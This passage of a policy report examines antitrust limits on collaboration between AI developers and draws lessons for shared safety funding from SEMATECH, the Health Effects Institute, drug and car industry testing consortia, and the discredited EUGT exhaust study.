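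A month earlier, Ferguson had described competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious" and said that building a competitive model seemed to be getting cheaper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, the leading developers are not yet well protected from new competitors, so they have more to gain from a barrier to entry, and allowing one would do more harm to competition.

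### Where the American agencies stand

Neither agency supports a broad exemption, but the Justice Department has sounded more open to guidance. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, said the division was watching collaboration between AI companies but was open to "creative solutions". By July the department and the FTC were revising the withdrawn guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Ferguson had voted against withdrawing them, so he may be more sympathetic to guidance than to an exemption.

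On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who by then led the division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay and makes Ferguson's suspicion easier to understand.

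The FTC has also opened an investigation into several AI companies, but it concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, not whether their safety work violates antitrust law.

### Joint research in the EU and the UK

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that meet four conditions. An agreement must improve production or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. Companies must judge for themselves whether their agreements meet these conditions, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

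Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts many joint research agreements from the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. Competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%, and every party must have full access to the results. An agreement to limit output or sales generally loses the exemption. The UK has a similar ban in the Competition Act 1998. A 2022 order provides a similar research exemption with the same 25% limit.

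A shared test by two small developers would probably qualify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might well have a combined share above 25%, depending on how a regulator defined the market. They could still run a shared test if it met the four conditions, which a published safety test should do fairly easily. A joint delay would be much harder to defend, as in the US.

### Does it help to have the government involved?

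Government involvement alone gives companies little legal protection. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of their plan and approved. The Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. A public grant or an official's attendance at meetings would probably not excuse an agreement on release dates either.

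The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that agreed to a delay at one of these meetings could not claim that the law required it.

Official guidance gives more protection, because an agency is unlikely to sue over conduct it has just approved. Guidance doesn't stop customers from suing, although Mondaq notes that a court may find the agency's view persuasive. Only legislation or a formal legal power gives companies certainty. British ministers can exclude agreements from the Competition Act for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. They used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic.

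A government can also reduce the risk by dealing with each company separately. When AISI tests an unreleased model, the developer shows it to officials and its rivals learn nothing. A co-funded programme could set its conditions in the same way, for example by requiring every developer it funds to allow four weeks of testing before a release. If officials chose the four weeks and each developer accepted separately, a court would have much less reason to infer an agreement between rivals. The protection would be weaker if the developers had first agreed on the four weeks among themselves and then asked the government to make it a condition of their grants.

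## What did public matching funds achieve in the SEMATECH chip consortium?

Fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH in August 1987, and the US government agreed to match what they paid into it. It is one of the best-documented cases of competitors sharing costs with a government. SEMATECH aimed to improve chip manufacturing rather than safety, but its members were as tempted to free-ride as AI developers are.

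The chipmakers joined because they were losing to Japan, which had overtaken the United States in chip production in 1985. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled in an account published by the National Academies that Japanese plants using the same equipment produced two to three times as many wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, in the same time. The Defense Department worried about relying on foreign chips for its weapons, so Congress authorised up to $100 million a year for five years.

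### What members paid and what they got

The law barred SEMATECH from taking more than half its funding from federal, state and local governments. By the end of 1991, members had contributed $393 million and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had contributed $370 million. These figures come from *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits federal spending for Congress.

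The public share was slightly larger than the matching funds alone, because five of the 13 members that answered GAO's questions had included some of their dues or staff costs in the overheads they charged on government contracts. Only three of the five gave figures, which totalled under $4 million. An AI programme would need a rule against charging these costs to government contracts, since frontier developers also sell to governments.

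Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2% of them, while one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3%. SEMATECH defended the scale by saying that every member had one vote and equal access to the technology. For *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium. Most said they had stayed out mainly because they couldn't afford the minimum payment.

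Member companies also lent staff to SEMATECH, typically for two years. In 1991, 219 of these assignees made up nearly 60% of its technical workforce. Almost all of the 19 former assignees GAO interviewed said they would do it again. Executives at member companies thought personal contact was the easiest way to transfer SEMATECH's technology to their companies.

Several rules discouraged companies from waiting for others to pay. A company that joined late owed dues for every year since the consortium began, and a member that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year.

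Non-members and equipment makers attacked the one-year ban, known as the equipment holdback. The equipment makers had a good argument, because they needed customers around the world to survive. In 1991 SEMATECH replaced the ban with a right for members to order and receive new machines first, which gave them a head start of about six to nine months. It also dropped a rule that kept its know-how exclusive to members for two years. By 1992 its board had agreed in principle to stop charging back dues, though nobody had seriously applied to join.

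### Did members spend more on research, or less?

In *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow test two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. The "commitment" hypothesis is that joining bound companies to spend more on research that greatly benefits other companies, instead of leaving it to their rivals. The "sharing" hypothesis is that companies pooled research each was already doing, so they learned as much for less money. Both could be partly true.

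Whether a government should fund a consortium depends partly on what the companies use it for. If they commit to research that benefits everyone, each is always tempted to drop out, so they may need a subsidy to stay. Companies that save money by sharing research already have a reason to cooperate, so Irwin and Klenow argue that sharing does not justify public funding.

They express a member's "effective" research, meaning the knowledge its research gives it, as:

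effective research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × total dues

Here λ is the government's matching rate, which is 1 for a one-to-one match, and θ is the value to a member of a dollar of SEMATECH's research relative to a dollar of its own. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales in dues. Total dues then equal 14% of one member's sales, and the match doubles this to 28%. Each member can cut its own research by 28θ% of sales without losing any knowledge. Its total research spending, including dues, then falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales.

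If SEMATECH's only effect were to commit its members to research spending, their spending would rise by at most the 1% of sales they paid in dues, or about $100 million a year combined.

Irwin and Klenow compared research spending by SEMATECH members and non-members, using accounts for 71 companies from 1970 to 1993. The data covered only firms whose main business was chips, so it included just six of the 14 founders and left out members such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. The six spent an average of 10.5% of sales on research before 1988 and 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' average rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

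Some of that rise may have come from new firms that did more research than those they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore controlled for lasting differences between companies, conditions in each year, and each company's age and previous year's research spending. They estimated that membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. They applied a rough middle figure of 1.4 points to members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion and calculated a cut of about $300 million a year.

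If that is right, the public money did not increase private research spending. The government put in about $100 million a year, while members cut their own research budgets, including dues, by three times as much. That need not have been a loss if members learned the same things for less money. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 founders about their budgets, and five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

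The formula also shows why SEMATECH needed compulsory dues and some way of excluding non-payers. A fall of 1.4 points implies that θ was about 0.086, so an extra dollar of dues, doubled by the government, would have brought the company that paid it only about 17 cents' worth of research. No company would volunteer money on those terms. But a company that paid its full 1% of sales got research worth 2.4% of sales, because it also shared in what the government and the other 13 members had paid for.

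The same arithmetic suggests that members would have gained slightly even without matching funds, getting value worth 1.2% of sales for the 1% they contributed. This rough calculation treats all members as identical and assumes non-members got nothing, although they could eventually buy the improved machines.

The $300 million estimate is open to doubt. If members were simply saving on research, their profits should have risen by about the same amount, or 1.4% of sales. Irwin and Klenow found that members' returns on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other firms. They consider this broadly consistent with sharing, but the increase is several times larger than the research savings would explain. Members probably had other advantages, and if the profit estimate wrongly includes the effects of those advantages, the research estimate may have a similar error. Irwin and Klenow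 found no clear effect on investment or productivity.

### The reply from Flamm and Wang

In *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Flamm and Wang reran Irwin and Klenow's analysis with some of the original data and code. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped their results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and that one estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 points, should have been a fall of 0.01. A version of the same calculation that gave more weight to larger companies still showed a fall of 1.53 points.

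The comparison group was also a poor match for the SEMATECH members. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips, and another 11 made only simple parts such as single transistors. All six members belonged to a small group of companies that made a broad range of chips. When Flamm and Wang compared members only with others in that group, they still estimated that membership lowered spending, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

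Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data but did not get a consistent estimate. The estimated effect on research spending ranged from a rise of about 1.2 percentage points to a fall of about 6.5, depending on the method and the companies included. A fall of 6.5 points isn't believable for companies that spent about 11% of sales on research. Flamm and Wang conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that the model behind both studies fits the industry badly.

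Their more important objection is that lower spending would not settle the argument about subsidy. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, companies that set budgets jointly spend less when spillovers are small, so spending could fall even under commitment.

Sharing research can also increase total research spending. Flamm and Wang describe a case like the following one, although the figures here are invented. If two companies must each spend $60 million on preliminary research and then $50 million on a product that will earn $100 million, each would lose $10 million by going ahead alone, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and makes a profit of $20 million. Their combined research spending rises from zero to $160 million. Irwin and Klenow's prediction of lower spending depends on SEMATECH's research replacing the members' own, and nobody has shown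 that it did.

Flamm and Wang also dispute the claim that sharing gives no reason for a subsidy. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1962 that an inventor may earn less from an invention than it is worth to society, even if nobody copies it, because the inventor cannot charge every user its full value. Some worthwhile research will therefore go unfunded unless the government helps. This argument makes a subsidy defensible in principle, but it doesn't show that SEMATECH needed one.

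In *Sematech* (1996), Irwin and Klenow say that government help for manufacturing research may be justified, because they had earlier found that a significant fraction of what a chip maker learns from production spills over to other firms. But they doubt whether SEMATECH increased that kind of research.

### Returns to members and their shareholders

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, looked at individual projects instead of company accounts. They compared what members put into a sample of projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993 with what they gained, and calculated the private rate of return. A company can use this rate to judge whether its dues were a good investment, but it leaves out the effects on customers, equipment makers and non-members. Finished projects may also have done better than those that SEMATECH abandoned or had yet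 to complete.

Studies like this are rare. In *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, Link and Finan (1997) say this is because consortium managers and members believe such evaluations would lack rigour. An AI programme could avoid some of the difficulty by asking its members to record each project's cost and expected use before it starts.

In a 1996 doctoral thesis summarised by Flamm and Wang, John Horrigan measured how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. The announcements clearly lifted the shares of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. They had little effect on the shares of companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members' shares rose, which suggests that investors expected the results to spread beyond the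 consortium.

Horrigan's finding points to another weakness in the research-spending estimates. The six members in Irwin and Klenow's data all mainly sold chips, and investors thought companies of that kind gained least. The effect on IBM's research budget could have been quite different, and neither study measured it.

### What the members said

For its July 1992 report, GAO asked all 14 founders whether SEMATECH had been worth the money.

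| Overall verdict in 1992 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Broke even or better | Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR |
| Broke even or better for the first time in 1991 | AT&T, Texas Instruments |
| Less than expected | Harris, LSI Logic |
| Gave examples of benefits but no overall verdict | Digital Equipment, Intel, Rockwell |
| Did not reply | Micron |

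NCR said that SEMATECH had brought new technology into its factories nine to 12 months sooner. Intel gave GAO no overall verdict, but it believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million for about $17 million a year, according to a trade magazine that Irwin and Klenow cite. These are the companies' own estimates, and in 1992 they had a reason to give high ones because Congress was deciding whether to renew the subsidy.

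GAO also asked whether members would make up the difference if the government cut its share from $100 million to $80 million. Ten of the 12 remaining members said or indicated that they would not. Yet when federal funding ended in 1996, members kept paying, and Flamm and Wang report that they paid more than before. Companies evidently have good reason to understate what they will pay while a government is still offering to share the cost.

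Flamm and Wang treat the members' later payments as the only certain evidence that a substantial share of them valued SEMATECH. This evidence is stronger than any questionnaire answer because the companies were spending their own money, but it doesn't show that they would have founded SEMATECH without government help. By 1996 the consortium already had a factory, a trained staff and nearly a decade of working relationships, and the government had paid for about half of that.

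DARPA told GAO that federal money had been critical in 1987, when many experts thought the companies could not cooperate. DARPA was defending its own programme, but its argument is plausible. Public money may do the most good at the start of a consortium, when companies don't yet know whether rivals will keep their promises.

### Who left, and why

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had stopped developing better ways to make chips and had begun giving money to equipment companies. SEMATECH had changed course after learning that its members planned to buy less than 40% of the machines for their advanced factories from American suppliers. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that work with equipment makers would take more than 60% of that year's budget, but GAO put the share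 for all outside research at about 48%.

SEMATECH's shift from manufacturing methods to equipment made free-riding easier. A member that learned a better manufacturing method could keep it inside its own factories, but an equipment maker wanted to sell an improved machine to non-members too. In GAO's second report, the president of VLSI Research, a firm that followed the industry, warned that SEMATECH would have a "free-rider" problem unless it gave members specific advantages. However, the ten non-members that GAO interviewed generally reported slight benefits at most. Half of them still thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately.

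LSI Logic and Harris told GAO that they had wanted help with yields and costs more than next-generation machines. All three companies that left seem to have done so because the programme no longer did the work they had joined for. There is no sign that any of them left to free-ride, expecting to get the same results free, so a larger matching grant would have been a poor way to keep them.

Members later used the notice period to bargain. According to Tech Monitor, Motorola was paying $20 million a year and had 20 staff at the consortium when it announced in 1998 that it would withdraw in two years unless the research priorities moved closer to its own. A long notice period gives a consortium time to respond to such a threat, and it gives a large contributor a way to press for changes while it still has a vote.

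Micron returned in February 2007, but only for a programme on cutting manufacturing costs. A spokesperson told Semiconductor Digest (2007) that the programme's goals were "better aligned for our business needs". An AI consortium could offer this kind of partial membership from the start, so a developer that wanted shared biological tests would not also have to pay for research on how models reason. However, companies might fund only the work that suits them and leave the least commercial projects without money.

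### What would have happened without it?

American chip makers recovered. VLSI Research found that the share of working chips on an average American wafer rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991, while the Japanese figure rose from 75% to 93%. It credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap from 15 percentage points to nine. Motorola had expected to buy most of the equipment for one new factory abroad, but later planned to buy almost 80% of it from American suppliers.

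But other things changed at the same time. The dollar fell, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery. GAO also said it was unclear how much of the change in market share was due to SEMATECH.

SEMATECH's effect is hard to measure because there was no identical industry without a consortium to compare with. Comparing members with non-members is flawed because the founders chose to join and were larger than most of the companies that stayed out, so the two groups might have diverged anyway. SEMATECH also affected non-members. If they spent more on research to keep up with members, for example, the members' spending would appear to have fallen even if it had not changed.

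None of the studies puts a value on customers' gains or on the secure chip supply that the Defense Department wanted. GAO complained in its second report that the government had not set criteria for deciding when to stop paying. A government that co-funds AI safety could do better by choosing its measures and collecting figures from developers before the programme begins. It would still struggle to find a comparison group, since there are only a few frontier developers and most of them might join.

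### How far does the case apply to AI safety?

SEMATECH's members had Japanese rivals in common, and the consortium kept those rivals out. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese company's American operation (Hitachi's according to Irwin and Klenow, NEC's according to Flamm and Wang). Better manufacturing was also what members needed to win back customers from Japanese companies. American AI developers have Chinese competitors, but a better safety test will not help them much in that competition, and fear of falling behind may make them less willing to spend time on testing.

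SEMATECH's members also had suppliers who could turn research into better equipment. Chip makers benefited from a project by buying the improved machines, and equipment makers earned money on each sale. Outside evaluators such as METR could similarly carry good methods from one AI developer to another. But developers can build and sell models without hiring an evaluator, whereas chip makers cannot make chips without equipment. Demand for evaluators will therefore be weaker unless customers, insurers or the law require testing.

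SEMATECH could reward its members by making non-members wait for new machines, with little risk to the public, because a nine-month delay only made a non-member's chip production a little less efficient. If a safety programme delayed sharing a test for biological risks for that long, an AI developer outside the programme might release a dangerous model before it could run the test, and the public could be harmed. This is a further reason for a safety programme to publish its tests immediately and reward members in other ways, such as by giving their engineers places on its staff.

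## What happened when drug makers and car makers shared safety testing?

Car makers and drug companies have shared the cost of finding out whether their products harm people. This is closer to what AI developers need to do than the work of SEMATECH, whose members pooled money to make better chips.

The longest-running of these programmes is the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston that funds research on vehicle emissions and other air pollution. In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates air pollution, distrusted each other's research. Greenbaum, who was HEI's president when he gave this account, describes the result in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022) as "dueling, defensive science". The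 two sides set up HEI in response in 1980.

The EPA and industry each pay about half of HEI's core costs. In 2000, industry's half came from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a federal grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020. If industry matched that over five years, each side paid about $5 million a year. Split evenly among 28 companies, industry's share would be less than $180,000 a year each, a small amount for research the law had already pushed them to do.

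### An institute that neither side controls

The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must both approve the members of HEI's board, and nobody affiliated with a sponsor can serve on it. The board then appoints two separate committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. The research committee chooses studies by open competition. When a study ends, the review committee examines the results and writes a critique, which HEI publishes with the report.

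Sponsors can suggest topics for the five-year research plan of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), but they have no part in choosing, supervising or reviewing the studies. HEI publishes results whether or not they suit its sponsors. Its *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) adds that outside auditors check studies partway through if the studies involve human subjects or are likely to be used by regulators.

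HEI also refuses to recommend policies. Greenbaum explains that the board feared people would read any later finding as support for a position HEI had already taken.

The sponsors still have some power because their funding comes up for renewal every five years. They can leave the institute, but they can't easily punish the scientists behind a single study. The sponsors also have opposing interests. Car makers worry that the EPA will exaggerate the danger, and the EPA worries that car makers will play it down, so both have a reason to insist on neutral scientists. A government that wants computing credits from an AI developer has less reason to insist on them.

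GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) is an early outside evaluation of HEI, which then had 49 projects under way, estimated to cost $15 million. Officials at the EPA and in industry considered HEI's work credible and objective, and GAO found no reason to stop the funding. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to its current decisions. That is a modest share for a sponsor paying half the cost, though some of the rest may have become useful later. GAO suggested more open dialogue between the EPA and HEI so they could agree on more projects.

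GAO also reported that the EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar. That ratio follows from the equal split and doesn't show whether the program increased total research spending. Car makers might have spent the same money on their own studies, as the 1977 law seemed to require. The gain may have been research that both sides believed, which the ratio doesn't measure.

### Checking the air-pollution studies

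HEI's independence faced a hard test in the late 1990s. Two earlier studies had linked fine particles in the air with higher death rates. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found mortality 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society's study followed 552,138 adults and found a 17% difference. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set new limits on fine particles.

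Critics in industry and Congress questioned the findings, and some demanded that the researchers publish their data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent check. They gave reviewers chosen by HEI access to the data, so outsiders could test the results without making participants' records public.

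The board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to reanalyze the data. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions at the start, and a special panel of HEI's review committee examined the final work. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how Krewski's team first audited a sample of the data and repeated the original calculations, then tried other methods to see whether the findings held.

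The repeated calculations gave almost the same results. The mortality difference was 28% in the Six Cities data, compared with 26% originally, and 18% in the Cancer Society data, compared with 17% originally. Accounting for other participant characteristics, such as physical activity and marital status, did not materially change the findings.

Some of the later tests weakened the link between particles and mortality. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar air and similar death rates, so they are not fully independent evidence. When the team allowed for this, the link shrank but did not disappear. It also shrank when they accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities data, it fell substantially when they included the decline in particle levels over time, but remained statistically significant.

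HEI published a report that upheld the evidence behind a contested regulation, even though industry paid about half of HEI's usual budget. The report also included results that critics of the regulation could use, a combination no sponsor could have bought. However, the data belonged to a university and a charity, so this is weaker evidence of how HEI would handle a car maker's own confidential data.

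The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) still lists the EPA as a sponsor, along with 19 vehicle and engine makers. The partnership has lasted 45 years, which is rare between a regulator and the companies it regulates.

### Drug companies test each other's tests

Drug companies all lose promising compounds that turn out to damage the liver, kidneys or another organ. According to Nature Biotechnology, these losses make up a third or more of all compounds that enter development. Companies want to detect the damage before they have spent years on a drug or injured a volunteer. They can look for a biomarker, a measurable sign of damage such as a protein that leaks into urine when kidney cells die.

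A company that discovers a biomarker has to persuade regulators that the marker works, and its own data may not be enough. In the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC), companies share their candidate markers and test each other's. One company might give rats a compound known to harm kidneys, measure a marker that a rival found, and examine the rats' kidney tissue under a microscope to see whether the marker matched the damage. A marker that works in several laboratories, on several compounds, is much more convincing than one tested only by the company that discovered it.

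The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit, runs the consortium. According to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, American, European and Japanese regulators advise the consortium during its work. Companies can therefore learn what evidence a regulator will want before they pay to collect it.

The approach had produced results by June 2008, when American and European regulators agreed to consider seven new kidney markers. These would supplement two established blood tests, according to PharmTech, which lists the markers. PSTC's members then included scientists from 16 companies, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to consider additional test results when assessing new*. Janet Woodcock, head of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, hoped that tests for people would follow.

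Safety markers for use in people took another ten years. BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018) reports that in October 2018 the FDA qualified a measure combining six urine markers. This means the regulator accepted it for a stated purpose, which was detecting kidney injury in healthy volunteers during the first trials of a drug. It was the FDA's first such decision for a safety marker in people.

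Amgen, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Merck and Pfizer helped pay for that work, along with C-Path and the foundation that supports the US National Institutes of Health, according to C-Path's *FDA accepts qualification plan for urine biomarker panel to allow earlier detection*. Any drug company can use a qualified marker for its stated purpose, so companies that paid nothing benefit too. The six companies may have paid anyway because a late drug failure costs each of them so much, and because those who run the studies influence which markers come first.

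A regulator's decision to accept a test is a stronger check on the work than the consortium's own praise. The decision shows that the test is reliable enough to use, but not how many injuries the test has prevented or how many drugs it has saved.

### Opening the archives

Drug companies also hold thousands of old animal studies, which they used to treat as competitive secrets. Many are in paper files that nobody can search. In January 2010, 13 drug companies joined universities and small software firms in eTOX, a seven-year project to put such data into one database and use it to predict whether a new compound will be toxic. Better predictions could save companies time and spare some animals.

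eTOX was part of the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. The EU contributed cash, and the companies contributed in kind. Rivals did not have to hand their files to each other. According to Lab News' *Big data for understanding small molecules*, an organisation called Lhasa Limited hosted and curated the database as an "honest broker", meaning an intermediary that all the companies trusted with their data.

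The partners also had to agree on who owned what and on a common vocabulary, since two laboratories may describe the same liver damage in different words. *The eTOX data-sharing project to advance in Silico drug-induced toxicity prediction* gives an interim count of more than 4,000 studies on over 1,400 compounds. That is a substantial amount of data, and rivals had never shared it before. The count doesn't measure how often the predictions kept a toxic compound out of development, which was the project's purpose.

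eTOX's successor, eTRANSAFE, set out to link animal results to what happens in people. CORDIS describes plans to again use an experienced honest broker to protect confidential data, so the partners evidently thought this part of eTOX was worth keeping.

### What is an old study worth?

The value of companies' in-kind contributions to IMI became disputed, and old toxicity studies show why it is hard to set. Suppose each of 4,000 studies originally cost €300,000, and a company now spends €3,000 per study finding the report, removing confidential details and entering the results. (Both costs are invented.) The companies' contribution is €1.2 billion if valued at the original cost of the studies, but €12 million if valued at the cost of sharing them.

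A matching grant should count the smaller figure, €12 million, because only that amount was additional. The companies had already paid for the studies for their own reasons. But researchers could not have bought the same data for €12 million, so that figure understates the database's value to them. A programme should record both figures and state which one it counts as the match.

AI developers' credits raise the same problem. A collection of past jailbreaks would make it worse, since it costs almost nothing to copy but might have taken a company's staff years to assemble. Organisers would do well to agree on how to value contributions before anyone makes them, while nobody yet knows whom the method will favour.

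### Six billion kilometres of test driving

The partners in Germany's PEGASUS project wanted to know how a company could show that a car that drives itself on motorways is safe. Fatal accidents are so rare that counting them in road tests would take more driving than any car maker could do alone. PEGASUS (2019) gives an average of 614 million kilometres between fatal accidents on German motorways, and calculates that showing with 95% confidence that a car halves this risk would take 6.14 billion kilometres of driving.

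Over that distance, human drivers would have about ten fatal accidents, and a car twice as safe about five. A car no safer than a human driver would have five or fewer by luck about 7% of the time, which is close to the 5% chance of error that 95% confidence allows. A much shorter test could not distinguish a safer car from a lucky one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 100 kilometres an hour would take 70 years to cover the distance, and a major software change might mean restarting the test.

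The partners instead collected the situations a car may face on a motorway and designed tests for them in simulators and on test tracks as well as on real roads. The project ran from January 2016 to June 2019. Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen took part, along with the testing company TÜV SÜD and suppliers such as Bosch. DLR's *PEGASUS* describes the German Aerospace Center, which coordinated the project, as a neutral participant.

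The German economics ministry paid €16.3 million (47%) of the project's €34.5 million cost, according to the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), which worked on the scenarios and tests. That left €18.2 million for the partners. Car makers had a strong reason to pay, because each had been developing its own method, and DLR expected a common one to help bring automated cars to market. A regulator or court is also more likely to trust a method that the whole industry uses.

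In May 2019, 17 partners presented a procedure for assessing automated driving (Pfeffer, 2019, *Manufacturers present Results on Automated Driving*). According to Bosch's *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht*, the partners worked out their methods on a specific system, a "highway pilot" that drives on motorways but may ask the driver to take over. The partners' reports describe their own work and do not establish that cars tested this way have fewer accidents.

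AI developers have much the same problem with rare disasters. They can't wait for enough accidents to measure the risk, and they may replace a model within months. Shared tests of dangerous situations are a sensible substitute, but they cover only situations that somebody has thought of. The ways people use a chatbot are also far harder to predict than driving on a motorway.

### The alcohol sensor that stayed in research

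In February 2008 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and a group of car makers began looking for a way to stop drunk people from driving. Their programme, the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), studies sensors that would detect when a driver is over the legal limit and keep the car from moving. According to DADSS, its car makers account for about 99% of American sales of cars and other light vehicles, so there were hardly any car makers outside the programme to free-ride on it.

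Drunk driving killed 10,076 people in 2013, and the budget for developing sensors to detect alcohol in drivers was small for a problem of that size. TRB's *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)* lists $5 million of funding for the first agreement. NHTSA says the car makers' group and the companies developing the sensors also contributed. It reports about $2.6 million of spending in the part of the 2013 financial year before a new agreement began.

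After more than nine years, the programme was still studying whether the technology was feasible. NHTSA's *In–Vehicle Alcohol Detection Research* (2017) reports "great strides", but it is the programme's own progress report. Part of the delay is probably technical, since a sensor must never strand a sober driver and must work in every climate.

Car makers also had only a weak incentive to install the sensor. A drunk driver's victims suffer most of the harm from a crash, whereas a drug company loses its own money when its drug fails. *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety* describes the programme as working towards a "voluntary, non-regulatory" measure. A car maker that installed the sensor first would have paid for it and risked annoying its sober customers, while its rivals could wait. Sharing the research did not change that. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule making this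 kind of technology standard in new cars, which would impose the cost on every company at once.

### Finding the failures

Programmes that survive are much easier to study than those that fail. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has a website, annual reports and sponsors who are happy to discuss it. A consortium that closes stops publishing, and its members have little reason to explain what went wrong. Any list of features that successful programmes share may therefore include some that failed programmes also had.

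One failure became a public scandal in early 2018. In 2007, Volkswagen, BMW, Daimler and the supplier Bosch had founded a research group on transport and health, known by its German initials, EUGT. Before it closed in 2017, EUGT paid an American laboratory to expose monkeys to diesel exhaust, in an experiment meant to show that modern diesel cars were clean. The Volkswagen they used had software that lowered its emissions under test conditions, so the exhaust was cleaner than what people would breathe on a road.

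The companies successfully shared the cost of EUGT, their joint research group. Its problem was that it included no opponent of the companies with the power to insist on neutral scientists. The American branches of BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen also sponsor the Health Effects Institute (HEI), where the US Environmental Protection Agency pays half the cost and helps approve the board. The contrast suggests that public funding matters as much for the control it brings as for the research it pays for.

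| Programme | What rivals shared | Who paid | What they delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEI | Research on emissions and health | EPA and industry, about half each | Nearly 400 studies and reviews by 2022 |
| PSTC | Tests for drug damage | Companies and non-profits, for the human kidney tests | Kidney markers that regulators accepted in 2008 and 2018 |
| eTOX | Unpublished animal studies | EU in cash, companies in kind | More than 4,000 studies at an interim count |
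| PEGASUS | Methods for testing automated cars | German government 47%, partners the rest | A common test procedure |
| DADSS | Research on alcohol sensors | US government, car makers and sensor companies | Still at the research stage in 2017 |
| EUGT | Research on exhaust and health | Car makers and a supplier | Discredited research |

### Which of these conditions do AI developers have?

The programmes that achieved the most addressed a cost that every member already had. AI developers meet this condition fairly well for dangerous capabilities, because each pays people to test for biological and cyber risks. They meet it less well for harms that fall mainly on outsiders, where they are more like the car makers in DADSS.

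The Frontier Model Forum and METR each provide only part of what Lhasa provided in eTOX. The Forum passes warnings between its members, but those members also oversee it. METR works inside two of the companies but does not run a shared database for them. An honest broker for AI could hold records of each company's failed safety tests and successful jailbreaks, and let approved researchers look for patterns without revealing which company supplied what. Hiding the source of the data would be harder than in eTOX, because there are fewer frontier developers and a jailbreak may work on only one company's model.

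HEI's ban on people with ties to sponsors would also be new to them. The Alignment Project's advisory board, for example, has included a member of OpenAI's board.

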